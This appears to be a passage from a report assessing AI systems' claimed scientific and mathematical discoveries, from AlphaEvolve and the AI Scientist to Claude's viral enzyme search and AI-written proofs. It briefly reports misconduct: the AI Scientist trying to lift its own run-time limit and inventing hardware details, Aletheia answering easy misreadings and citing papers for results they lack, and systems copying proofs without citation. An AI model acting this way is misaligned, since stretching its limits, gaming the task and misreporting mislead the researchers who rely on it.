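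AlphaEvolve's best-known result was a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Novikov and colleagues called this the first improvement on Strassen's method in that setting for 56 years. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) note in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* that someone had announced a similar result earlier, so it is uncertain whether AlphaEvolve was first.

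Dumas and colleagues also asked whether the complex numbers were necessary. They analysed the symmetries of AlphaEvolve's method and found that two of its 48 terms could generate all the others. They found a change of coordinates that turned every coefficient into an ordinary fraction. Their version also needs 48 multiplications, but it works in any number system that allows division by two. It does not work in arithmetic modulo 2, where AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication method still applies.

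| Matrices | Arithmetic | Earlier best | AI result | Later result by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | Modulo 2 | 49 | 47 (AlphaTensor) | |
| 5×5 | Modulo 2 | 98 | 96 (AlphaTensor) | 95, then 93 |
| 4×5 by 5×5 | Ordinary | 80 | 76 (AlphaTensor) | |
| 4×4 | Complex numbers | 49 | 48 (AlphaEvolve) | 48 without complex numbers |
| 3×4 by 4×7 | Complex numbers | 66 | 63 (AlphaEvolve) | 63 without complex numbers |

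In 1970 Abraham Waksman showed how to multiply 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers with 46 multiplications, fewer than any of the other 4×4 methods use. But his method works only when a × b equals b × a, which is generally false for matrices. It therefore can't be used to multiply large matrices by splitting them into blocks, which is what makes the other methods' savings valuable.

AlphaEvolve was also much more general than AlphaTensor. Novikov and colleagues tried it on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. These rates are unusually informative because they include the failures, although the researchers had chosen problems that a program could score.

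Google also used AlphaEvolve to improve its own computing systems, including code that helps train Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve runs on. Google reported that the improved code cut Gemini's training time by about 1%. This is a small but real case of AI contributing to AI research, although engineers chose which code to improve and how to measure the improvement.

Writing a good scoring program can be a large part of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions. Other systems also seem able to do much of the searching. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source alternative that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. Once people have turned a question into something a program can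 score, the choice of search system may matter less than AlphaEvolve's fame suggests.

### Does a given objective rule out discovery?

These systems solved only what Battleday and Gershman call the "easy problem" of science, however hard it is in practice. The "hard problem" is formulating the question, which means deciding what a theory should explain and what constraints it must satisfy. They describe great scientists as "ordinary optimizers of extraordinary optimization problems".

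A machine can make a discovery by answering someone else's question, just as a person can. Fan Chung proved a conjecture that the computer program Graffiti had generated, and her proof was still a discovery. Hassabis and Jumper won a Nobel Prize for work on a problem that biologists had been discussing for decades.

Battleday and Gershman reply that even routine science isn't a list of ready-made optimisation problems, as graduate students learn when they look for a project. They make a good point about how much people usually have to add. Anfinsen's work did not give DeepMind a format for the answer, a training set or a measure of error. The researchers had to find or design all three for AlphaFold 2, and they changed the question along the way.

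It also matters how much of the answer the objective contains. Eureqa's scoring rule included some of the physics that Eureqa was supposed to discover. AlphaTensor's game contained little more than the definition of matrix multiplication, which a mathematician working on the problem would also have. AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication method therefore meets Żytkow's standard of being first to propose and justify something, since completing the game proves that the method works. The halicin network only proposed molecules, and people justified the claim in the laboratory. AlphaFold 2 outputs a confidence estimate for a new structure, but confirming the structure still takes an experiment.

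A machine can therefore make a discovery while pursuing an objective it was given, but being given the objective limits its autonomy. Scientists often realise halfway through that they are working on the wrong problem, and Battleday and Gershman argue that formulating and solving problems are parts of the same cycle. The transporter at CASP is a small example, because AlphaFold 2 had learned to predict a likely structure and it was people who noticed that one structure was not enough.

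People may also have to find the general idea in a machine's answer. *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) describes programs that design physics experiments no human had managed to devise. Physicists usually needed weeks to understand why a design worked. Krenn's group then built Theseus, a program that makes experiments easier to understand by representing them as simplified graphs. With its help, the physicists immediately understood the idea behind one solution and extended it to a wider class of quantum experiments.

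AlphaEvolve weakened one of the main reasons for scepticism in the 1990s, that each new field seemed to need its own representation. Computer code can describe a geometric construction, a schedule for a data centre or part of a chip, so the same system could work on all three. Users still had to write a scoring program, and often had to decide whether AlphaEvolve should write the solution directly or write a program to search for it. But this is much less work than designing a new discovery program for every field, so forecasters should have expected results to spread quickly to other problems that a computer could score.

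They had much less reason to expect the same speed where experiments are slow or nobody agrees on what counts as a good answer. They also could not infer that machines would be unable to choose good problems. Nobody had asked these systems to choose one, so their results are weak evidence either way.

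## How have claims for language-model scientists held up?

Since 2024, companies have given language models far more of the research process than AlphaFold 2 or AlphaEvolve handled. The new systems read papers, propose hypotheses, write and run code, and draft the results, and their makers often call them scientists. Claims that these systems are useful have held up better than claims that they are original. Several of their suggestions worked in laboratory tests, and most of their data analysis is accurate. But their best-known findings were usually close to results that people had already published, or had worked out but not yet published.

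### The AI Scientist and its workshop paper

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, released The AI Scientist in August 2024 with researchers from the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia. *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026) credits it with pioneering full automation from idea to manuscript. The AI Scientist worked only on machine learning, where an experiment is a computer program. People gave it a small working program, such as one that trains a simple language model, and it listed ways to change that program. It searched a database of papers to check whether each idea was new, edited the code, ran the experiments, plotted the results and wrote a paper. Another language-model program then reviewed the paper. The whole process cost about $15 per paper.

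*AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that the developers let the system edit its own experiment code but set a time limit on each run. When some experiments took too long, the system tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. It also made up details. It had no way of knowing what type of chip had run its experiments, but it named one in a paper and got it wrong.

Joeran Beel, Min-Yen Kan and Moritz Baumgart tested this first version independently in early 2025. Five of its twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. The novelty check relied on simple keyword searches and labeled well-established techniques as new. The papers cited few sources, most of them old, and some contained placeholder text instead of a conclusion. In one experiment meant to save energy, the system reported better accuracy from a method that used more computing. The evaluators compared the work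 to that of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline, but they were impressed that a machine could produce a complete paper for so little money.

A second version, in April 2025, no longer needed people to supply a starting program. It tried many variants of an experiment, organised as branches of a tree, and continued from the promising ones. Sakana submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, with the organisers' consent. Reviewers knew that some submissions might come from a machine but not which ones. They gave one paper scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and rejected the other two. Sakana withdrew the successful paper before publication, as it had agreed.

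The accepted paper tested a way of encouraging neural networks to combine things they had already learned, and reported that it didn't help. That suited the workshop, which was about disappointing results. The system wrote every word of the three submissions, but people had given it the workshop's broad topic, and Sakana's staff had picked the three they thought were good enough from a larger number of generated papers.

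Sakana itself says that workshops typically accept 60–70% of submissions, compared with 20–30% at the main conference, and that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. One acceptance from three hand-picked papers is no better than an ordinary researcher would expect. It also does not give a success rate over all attempts, because reviewers never saw the papers that people discarded. It did show that a machine could write a paper that specialists would accept without knowing where it came from. The first version's papers had given little reason to expect this only months earlier.

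In May 2025 another company, Intology, announced that the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, which is harder to get into than a workshop, had accepted a paper by its system, Zochi. The paper was about getting language models to break their safety rules over several turns of conversation. People had made the figures and fixed the formatting. The acceptance showed that the earlier workshop result, only weeks old, was not the limit of what such systems could do.

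### Google's co-scientist and the borrowed tails

Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, was meant to help biologists choose what to test. A scientist describes a goal in ordinary language and can attach papers. Several copies of Google's Gemini model generate hypotheses, criticise them and debate which of two is better. The system ranks the hypotheses by their wins and losses, as chess federations rank players, and rewrites the best ones. A high rank means only that Gemini rated a hypothesis above the others, so laboratories still have to test whether it is true.

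José Penadés and Tiago Costa at Imperial College London ran the best-known test. They study stretches of DNA that spread between bacteria inside the shells of viruses, and they wanted to know how one family of these elements gets into so many different species. Their experiments had already given them the answer, but they had not yet published it. The elements make their own shells but take tails from various viruses, and the tail determines which bacteria the elements can enter. After two days, the co-scientist ranked this explanation first. Penadés told the BBC that he had emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, which it did not.

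News reports contrasted those two days with the biologists' decade of work. New Scientist then pointed out that Penadés's group had reported in the title of a 2023 paper that these elements steal tails from viruses, and that the co-scientist had received this paper with the question. The remaining step was to realise that the tails could come from viruses that infect different species. Penadés said that everything "was already published, but in different bits". Swanson looked for the same kind of link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, and finding such links is useful. But the co-scientist did not produce the published findings or prove the answer, and that work had taken up much of the biologists' decade.

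In another test, Gary Peltz's laboratory at Stanford asked the co-scientist for ways to treat liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. It suggested three kinds of drug that alter how cells switch genes on and off. Two reduced scarring in small clumps of liver tissue grown from human cells. Peltz had also chosen two targets himself, and drugs against those had no effect. This is one of the few direct comparisons between a system's choices and an expert's, but it covers only five choices. Steven O'Reilly, a researcher at the biotechnology company Alcyomics, told New Scientist that the co-scientist's drugs were already well known to work against fibrosis. If so, the system chose better than Peltz by relying on what other people had found.

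In Google's third example, specialists chose drugs to test against leukaemia from the co-scientist's list of existing drugs. Several killed leukaemia cells in a dish, including KIRA6, which nobody had reported trying against this form of the disease. The KIRA6 finding is the most plausibly new of the three results, but many compounds that kill cancer cells in a dish never become treatments.

### Robin's eye drug

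The co-scientist's experiments mostly tested a list once. Robin, which the non-profit FutureHouse described in May 2025, also used the results to decide what to do next. It worked on dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in old age. Robin read the literature and proposed helping a layer of cells at the back of the eye with one of its normal jobs, swallowing and digesting the worn-out tips of light-sensing cells. It suggested a way to measure this in cultured cells and listed drugs to try.

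People ran the experiments. One compound, Y-27632, made the cells engulf more material, and Robin proposed measuring which genes' activity had changed. Its analysis picked out ABCA1, a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells. The best of the drugs Robin suggested next was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. FutureHouse reported that Robin had produced all the hypotheses, experimental plans and data analysis in its paper's main text.

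Y-27632 and ripasudil both block an enzyme called ROCK. In 2015, Souska Zandi and colleagues had already linked ROCK to macular degeneration and shown in mice that blocking it reduced the abnormal blood vessels of the wet form of the disease. Robin's new contribution was therefore limited to proposing a particular drug for the dry form, for a different reason. The evidence was that cultured cells swallowed more, which is far from showing that patients would keep their sight.

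Robin still went further than most rival systems because a result changed its next proposal, as in Adam's cycles. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) wrote that laboratories had confirmed several findings by AI scientists but that evidence of a complete loop, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, was "still often anecdotal". One reason is that biological tests are slow and expensive and may give only part of the answer.

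### How accurate is Kosmos?

In November 2025, FutureHouse's commercial spin-off Edison Scientific released Kosmos, which analyses data that a laboratory has already collected, so it doesn't have to wait for experiments. A scientist supplies a dataset and an objective. For up to 12 hours, Kosmos alternates between analysing the data and searching the literature, and records its findings in a shared store that guides its next tasks. In an average run, it reads about 1,500 papers and writes 42,000 lines of code. Each statement in its final report links to the supporting code or paper so that readers can check it.

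Ludovico Mitchener and colleagues at Edison had independent scientists check 102 statements from three reports. The scientists judged 79.4% of them accurate, but accuracy depended heavily on the type of statement.

| Type of statement | Checked | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Claims about the literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines evidence | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |

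The last figure is rough because it rests on only 19 interpretive statements, but the gap is large and fits Edison's warning elsewhere that Kosmos often pursues results that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant. Edison also recommends running Kosmos several times on the same objective, so someone then has to decide which run to believe. Of the seven steps of research, Kosmos is strong at testing and much weaker at interpreting the outcome and recognising what matters.

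Mitchener and colleagues presented seven discoveries. Three matched human findings that were either posted as preprints or not yet released, and Kosmos had not looked at those manuscripts during its runs. These matches are good evidence that its methods work, as Adam's rediscoveries were, but weaker evidence that it worked independently where a public preprint could have been in the language model's training data. The team described the other four discoveries as new. One was a proposed explanation for why certain brain cells are vulnerable in old age. Kosmos found that these cells become less active in making proteins that keep a particular fat on the inner side of the cell's membrane. When that fat appears on the outside, it can prompt immune cells to eat the cell.

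Scientists who worked with Kosmos estimated that an average run did the equivalent of six months of their own work. They were guessing how long it would have taken them to do work they had not done, and the estimate excludes the time spent collecting the data. But even if it is several times too high, a 12-hour run would save weeks of a skilled person's time.

### Are the ideas new?

In each case, people later argued about what was already known. Controlled studies can provide better evidence because experts judge many ideas at once without knowing where they came from.

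In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto at Stanford ran the best-known study of research ideas generated by a language model. They asked 49 specialists in language processing to each write a research idea, had a model generate ideas on the same topics, and put all the ideas into the same format and style. Reviewers scored the model's ideas at 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the specialists' at 4.84, but rated the model's ideas slightly less feasible. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the model generated on a topic were distinct.

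Two later studies weakened the finding, the first by checking for copying that reviewers may have missed. Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi at the Indian Institute of Science asked 13 experts to examine 50 AI-written research proposals and papers, this time with instructions to look for earlier work that used the same method. The experts found that 24% of the documents paraphrased an existing paper or borrowed heavily from one, and the original papers' authors confirmed the matches. Standard plagiarism software missed these cases because the wording was new. Readers tend to assume that a proposal's central idea has not been copied, and reviewers who assume this will overrate a system that copies without acknowledgement.

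A machine's idea may overlap with earlier work for reasons other than copying. In *AI Finds A Way*, Jeff Clune, one of the AI Scientist's developers, speculated that in one case a machine and a person had drawn on the same knowledge and independently arrived at similar hypotheses. People often do this too. The result isn't new whether the system copied the idea or reached it independently. But the distinction matters more to a forecaster than to a journal, because a system that reaches a good idea independently is more capable than one that rewords it.

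Si, Hashimoto and Yang then tested whether the model's ideas held up when researchers carried them out. In a 2025 study, they randomly assigned ideas from people and from the model to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and writing a short paper. New reviewers scored the papers without knowing who had proposed the ideas. Scores fell for both groups, but much further for the model's ideas, on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The model's earlier lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. With results to examine, reviewers noticed weak performance and missing comparisons that might not show in a proposal.

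This is a serious problem for any claim based on how promising a machine's ideas look. But both Stanford studies used ideas from a 2024 model, all in one field, so they provide little evidence of how good a late-2026 model is at the same task. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), which presents a research system from November 2026, still reports that language models have had less success in generating hypotheses than in coding and reviewing literature. Its designers let scientists choose the hypotheses and had the system implement them, though they also included a mode in which the system chooses the hypotheses.

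### Claude and the viral enzymes

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The announcement, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), also introduced the company's new biology laboratory. Bacteria often use reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, to defend against viruses. Biologists have turned some of these enzymes into laboratory tools, which was a good reason to look for more.

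Researchers usually search a huge genetic database by writing a program that looks for features chosen in advance. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the technical report behind the announcement, that such a program misses oddities nobody thought to include, and that experts who could notice them don't have time to read billions of sequences. Anthropic wanted to know whether a language model could do that reading.

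People asked Claude, in a single brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins. Constantin (2026) explains in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that one agent planned and ran each task, another reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks as they went. The technical report gives 949 sessions and 21.5 hours, which the company's announcement rounds to 950 agents and 21 hours. The agents collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, narrowed them to about 3,500 candidate systems, and wrote up roughly 20 for people to read (19 in the technical report).

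An agent found the system that made the news during a side investigation, when it was reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme and wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed a report. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and 3 to 21 copies of a DNA unit about 200 letters long. CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool, also has evenly spaced repeats, but ART has none of the genes that normally accompany CRISPR.

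Anthropic's scientists did all the bench work. They found that the cell copies the repeats into a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data from one virus, these made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA fifteen minutes after infection, so the repeats probably have a function, though nobody knows what it is. The scientists have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on those RNAs, and there is no evidence that ART can edit genes.

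#### How much did Claude do?

Anthropic's accounts differ slightly on how much its scientists did. In the announcement, they contributed only the initial prompt and the laboratory work. But the technical report, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), describes a search that ran without human intervention, followed by a phase in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely".

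The search is still an unusually good example of autonomy. The agents spotted the repeats without being given that step by people, and the logs recorded it as it happened. Nobody has a comparable record of how AM reached the prime numbers. People did choose the enzyme family and the database, and they later decided what to do with the reports. ART was also one of about 20 reports, so the fact that it was interesting is little evidence of how good the others were.

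Some biologists objected to the word "discovery". *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes coverage in MIT Technology Review, quotes a biologist's widely shared post arguing that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin said that such systems do "grunt work" very well when specialists direct them, and pointed out that the report's six authors include four senior molecular biologists. Feng Zhang of MIT, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, found the result "genuinely intriguing" and worth investigating.

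The objection about function is partly right. CRISPR began as an unexplained pattern of repeats, and biologists rightly remember the people who noticed it, but biologists have also noticed many patterns that led nowhere. Until someone finds out what ART does, nobody can tell whether it is like CRISPR or like those other patterns. An unexplained pattern can still be a discovery if it is new.

#### Had someone already found it?

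Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says that the discovery was not new. Anthropic acknowledges that the enzyme was already in the literature and bases its claim to novelty on the repeats and the partner gene. Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022 in "jumbo" phages, viruses with unusually large genomes, and his team nicknamed them "jumbotrons". He told the New York Times that the team had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published any of it.

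They had, however, put it into Claude. The team regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, and Mestre kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems on a private account. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) quotes him telling CNN in October that Anthropic's result is "essentially the same finding". He had earlier worried that the company might have trained newer models on his material. He told CNN that he was not accusing Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and could not show that it had. He thought it more likely that the search, which the company called autonomous, had relied on a good deal of existing knowledge and human direction.

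Anthropic denied using his work. It said that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. It did not answer CNN's request for comment. On 11 October it posted the study as a preprint on bioRxiv, a public server for biology papers.

Whether Claude was the first to find ART is a separate dispute from how it found ART. If Mestre's drafts describe the same repeats and partner gene, Claude was not first. Dated drafts could settle that, but outsiders have not been able to compare them with the preprint. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, gave Mestre some support when he told the New York Times that "many of us know about these systems", though researchers could know about the enzymes without knowing about the repeats. Claude could not have found results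 on private computers by searching the literature.

It is harder to establish whether Claude found the pattern independently. As evidence that it did, Yoon and colleagues offer the session logs and signals they identified inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. They attribute the agent's observation to those signals. Copying is less likely if the model can detect repeats itself, but this doesn't rule out that something in the training data made the enzyme look worth examining, and Anthropic's own staff did the analysis. Penadés had the same suspicion about Google in 2025, and a published paper supplied with the question turned out to account for much of the match.

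If Claude independently rediscovered in 21 hours a pattern that a specialist group had found and thought worth years of study, that would still be evidence of skill at this kind of search, though the group deserves credit for finding it first. Dismissing the result entirely would require showing that Claude had help, and nobody has shown that.

### Who builds the loop?

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) makes a more general version of Finkelstein's complaint. It observes that most later systems, like Adam, produce results within a loop that people engineered in advance. On this view, the systems are not made for autonomous discovery, even if their makers describe them that way, because people make the hardest decisions before the systems start.

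That describes the AI Scientist and the co-scientist well. It fits the enzyme search less well, since agents there opened their own tasks and found something outside the main line of work. The strongest evidence against that description comes from ScientistTwo, a Google system. *ScientistTwo* (2026) reports that, once a person gives the system a problem, it finds the best existing methods, proposes new ones, runs the experiments and writes the paper "without human intervention". Its developers tested it on 107 problems from papers accepted at the leading machine-learning conferences, and it reportedly improved on the published method in 86 of them.

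That is a success rate of 80%, counting failures, on work that specialists had judged good enough to publish. Two years earlier, five of the AI Scientist's twelve experiments failed to run. Beel and colleagues' evaluation described what one system did in 2024, and a forecaster who took it as a description of what language models can do would have been badly surprised.

The result is limited evidence of novelty, because the language model may have read a later paper that had already improved on the published method. Beating the original would then require no new idea. An improvement counts as a discovery only if nobody had published a better method by the time ScientistTwo ran. The size of the gains and whether they carry over to other data also matter, because a system that tries many variants can find one that does well on a particular test by luck.

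ScientistTwo also started with more than a question, because a machine-learning conference paper usually comes with data, a measure of success and a score to beat, and its authors have already established that the problem is worth working on. This puts the system at level 3 on King's scale, where a machine chooses and runs experiments within a question that people set. The argument about the loop is therefore right about where people still contribute, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that a machine can do little inside the loop. Much of the everyday work of improving AI systems is trying to beat a known score on a known test, and a machine that can do this four times out of five can be valuable to an AI company even if people choose its problems.

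## How autonomous is AI mathematics?

AI systems can now solve famous open problems in mathematics, often after a single prompt. The work left to people is mostly choosing the problem and working out what the proof means. This change took about a year. In October 2025, OpenAI's most publicised mathematical claim was discredited because its model had found the answers in published papers.

### Ten problems that people had already solved

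Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs the online database of Erdős problems. In October 2025 Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, reported that GPT-5 had identified ten problems that were "listed as open" there and had made progress on eleven more. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found existing references that contained the solutions, and Weil later deleted his post.

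GPT-5 did a literature search, which was useful to anyone who wanted to know which problems were still open, and Weil described the results as new solutions. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrongly blamed the model, writing that it had taken answers from the internet and presented them as its own.

Other people soon made the same mistake with better models. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two amateurs in their early twenties, gave batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. They found that the model made little progress if they told it a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problems look easier. On Christmas morning, Barreto announced what he believed was the first Erdős problem solved fully autonomously by a language model. A few hours later,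 another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977.

By 4 January 2026 the pair had solved another problem, number 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier solution. A second AI tool checked the logic of the proof, and another member of the site had ChatGPT write it up.

### Aletheia's 700 attempts

Successes like this are weak evidence of how often the models fail. To find out, Feng and colleagues ran Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia on all 700 problems that Bloom's database listed as open in early December 2025.

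Aletheia has three parts, all using the language model Gemini. A generator writes a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, a verifier looks for errors and a reviser tries to fix them. The cycle repeats until the verifier approves the proof or Aletheia reaches a preset limit. Checking the proof separately helps because the model can recognise flaws that it missed while writing. Feng and colleagues suggest that it may miss them because training encourages it to bluff, or because a long chain of reasoning makes a wrong conclusion look well supported.

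Mathematicians then graded the answers.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia returned as potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| New and autonomous, at least in part | 4 |

Aletheia therefore produced something new for about 0.6% of the problems. Of the four new results, two were complete solutions and two answered one part of a longer question. Feng and colleagues inconsistently list a fifth problem, 935, as both an autonomous solution and a rediscovery. They judged that none of the new results would make a research paper on its own.

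Fifty answers were technically correct but did not answer the intended question. When a question was ambiguous, Aletheia tended to choose the easiest reading to answer, even when an expert would have seen that Erdős could not have meant it. It also cited real papers for results they did not contain.

Aletheia did better on a problem from its makers' own research. Feng and two colleagues had calculated some examples of eigenweights, a family of constants in arithmetic geometry, but did not know how to find them all. Aletheia found a general method without human intervention, using techniques from a field the mathematicians didn't know well. Feng and colleagues rate this result as publishable and essentially autonomous. However, the result came from work on a wider set of research problems, and Aletheia made no progress by itself on most of them.

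### First Proof's unpublished answers

The Erdős problems are a poor test of originality because a solution may already exist in an obscure paper. First Proof, a project run by academic mathematicians, avoids this by using questions that arose in its contributors' research and whose answers they have proved but not released.

Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* reports that eleven mathematicians contributed pieces of their own unpublished proofs to the first batch of problems, in February 2026, and that anyone could take a week to try them. The organisers did not grade the answers or verify how much people had helped the AI.

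The second batch had much stricter rules. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems themselves, giving each 24 hours to answer ten problems with no human interaction after the start. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and academic teams had built the other three on top of public models. At least two expert referees graded each answer without knowing which system had produced it.

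Seven of the ten problems received at least one answer that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. One system solved a problem about random processes with a method that differed from the human proof and impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry.

The referees often complained that the systems explained routine steps at length and hurried over the hardest ones. Three systems solved a problem in discrete geometry by adapting a proof that the problem's contributor had already published for a similar question. Several answers followed the wording of the published proof line by line and reused its labels without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a human who had done this would have faced a plagiarism complaint.

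This is good evidence of autonomy in proving theorems. The batch was harder because the organisers had excluded problems that some other leading models could solve in a preliminary test. But every problem had a known proof of at most eight pages, and an open problem may not have a proof that short.

### From one disproof to hundreds of results

#### May: unit distances

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Erdős. Suppose you place *n* points on a flat surface and count the pairs exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that even in the best arrangements, this count grows only slightly faster than *n*. The model found arrangements with more pairs than this, using ideas from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem.

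OpenAI had picked the question, since it was testing the model on open problems. Nine mathematicians discussed the proof in a companion paper and gave a simpler version. One of them, Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the result to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation". Three months earlier, Feng and colleagues knew of no autonomous result that came close to that standard.

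Human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks. Four of them, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture.

#### August: ten results from Astra

The next release, on 1 August, covered ten long-standing problems in areas from sphere packing to group theory. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an internal version of the company's Astra model generated the mathematical arguments. People then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts. Finally, Astra translated each argument into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof line by line.

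OpenAI said that finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in computing. Its wording suggests that this was the total, although the programmer Simon Willison took it as the cost of each result. Either figure is tiny by the standards of academic research, but neither includes the cost of working on problems that Astra failed to solve.

Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI had not said how many problems it tried. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that the company had tried other major problems without success (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). A Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), relayed a rumour from the mathematician Frank Calegari's blog that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems, which would make the success rate 2%. A contributor to the newsletter Understanding AI guessed that the rate was at most 1–5%.

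The August results also included no comparison with existing models, so the mathematician Levent Alpöge gave the same ten problems to Anthropic's Claude Fable and had five solutions within a day. By his account, Fable worked autonomously from a generic prompt, without internet access. Part of OpenAI's achievement was therefore giving these problems to a model at all, since a model that other people already had could have solved some of them.

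#### October: 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. The company had tried about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing time at the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

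The release included a 199-page paper in which OpenAI's model proved a result that mathematicians had thought far out of reach. The zeta function is a formula whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the zeros in question lie on one vertical line, at 1/2. Until October, nobody could rule out zeros in any strip beside that line, however thin. The model proved that there are none beyond 7/8. Tim Santens, one of the mathematicians quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had considered such a result "complete science fiction".

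This was not one of the three-hour results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that OpenAI obtained it outside its standard procedure, and infers that it took far more computing. It adds that the company published its prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results. Outsiders can't check whether the prompts for the other 362 problems contained useful hints.

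OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction the other two relied on. Fourteen more papers needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Errors can spread when papers in a release build on one another. For example, the proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, depends on two other new results released the same day.

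#### November: VP ≠ VNP and the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, about six weeks after the October release, Alpöge and Anthropic's internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis. Both results limit the error in a formula that estimates how many primes there are below a given number *x*. The October proof limited the error to roughly *x*^(7/8), and the Riemann hypothesis limits it to roughly the square root of *x*. If *x* is 10²⁴, the limit falls from about 10²¹ to about 10¹², ignoring smaller factors.

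Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson described in a November post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Computer scientists had been trying to prove this since the late 1970s. It concerns the permanent and the determinant, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. Both combine the same products of entries, but the permanent adds them all, while the determinant adds half and subtracts the other half. The subtractions allow shortcuts, so a computer can find the determinant of a large grid quickly. The new proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. The number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Astra's best result on the permanent in August had been far weaker, a minimum of about *n*⁴/log *n* operations for a restricted kind of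 calculation.

Both VP ≠ VNP proofs came with Lean versions. People had chosen both November problems decades or more before any machine could work on them; the Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859. How much a person guided the models towards the proofs is a separate question, and the difficulty of the theorems is no evidence about it.

### What does 372 out of 4,000 mean?

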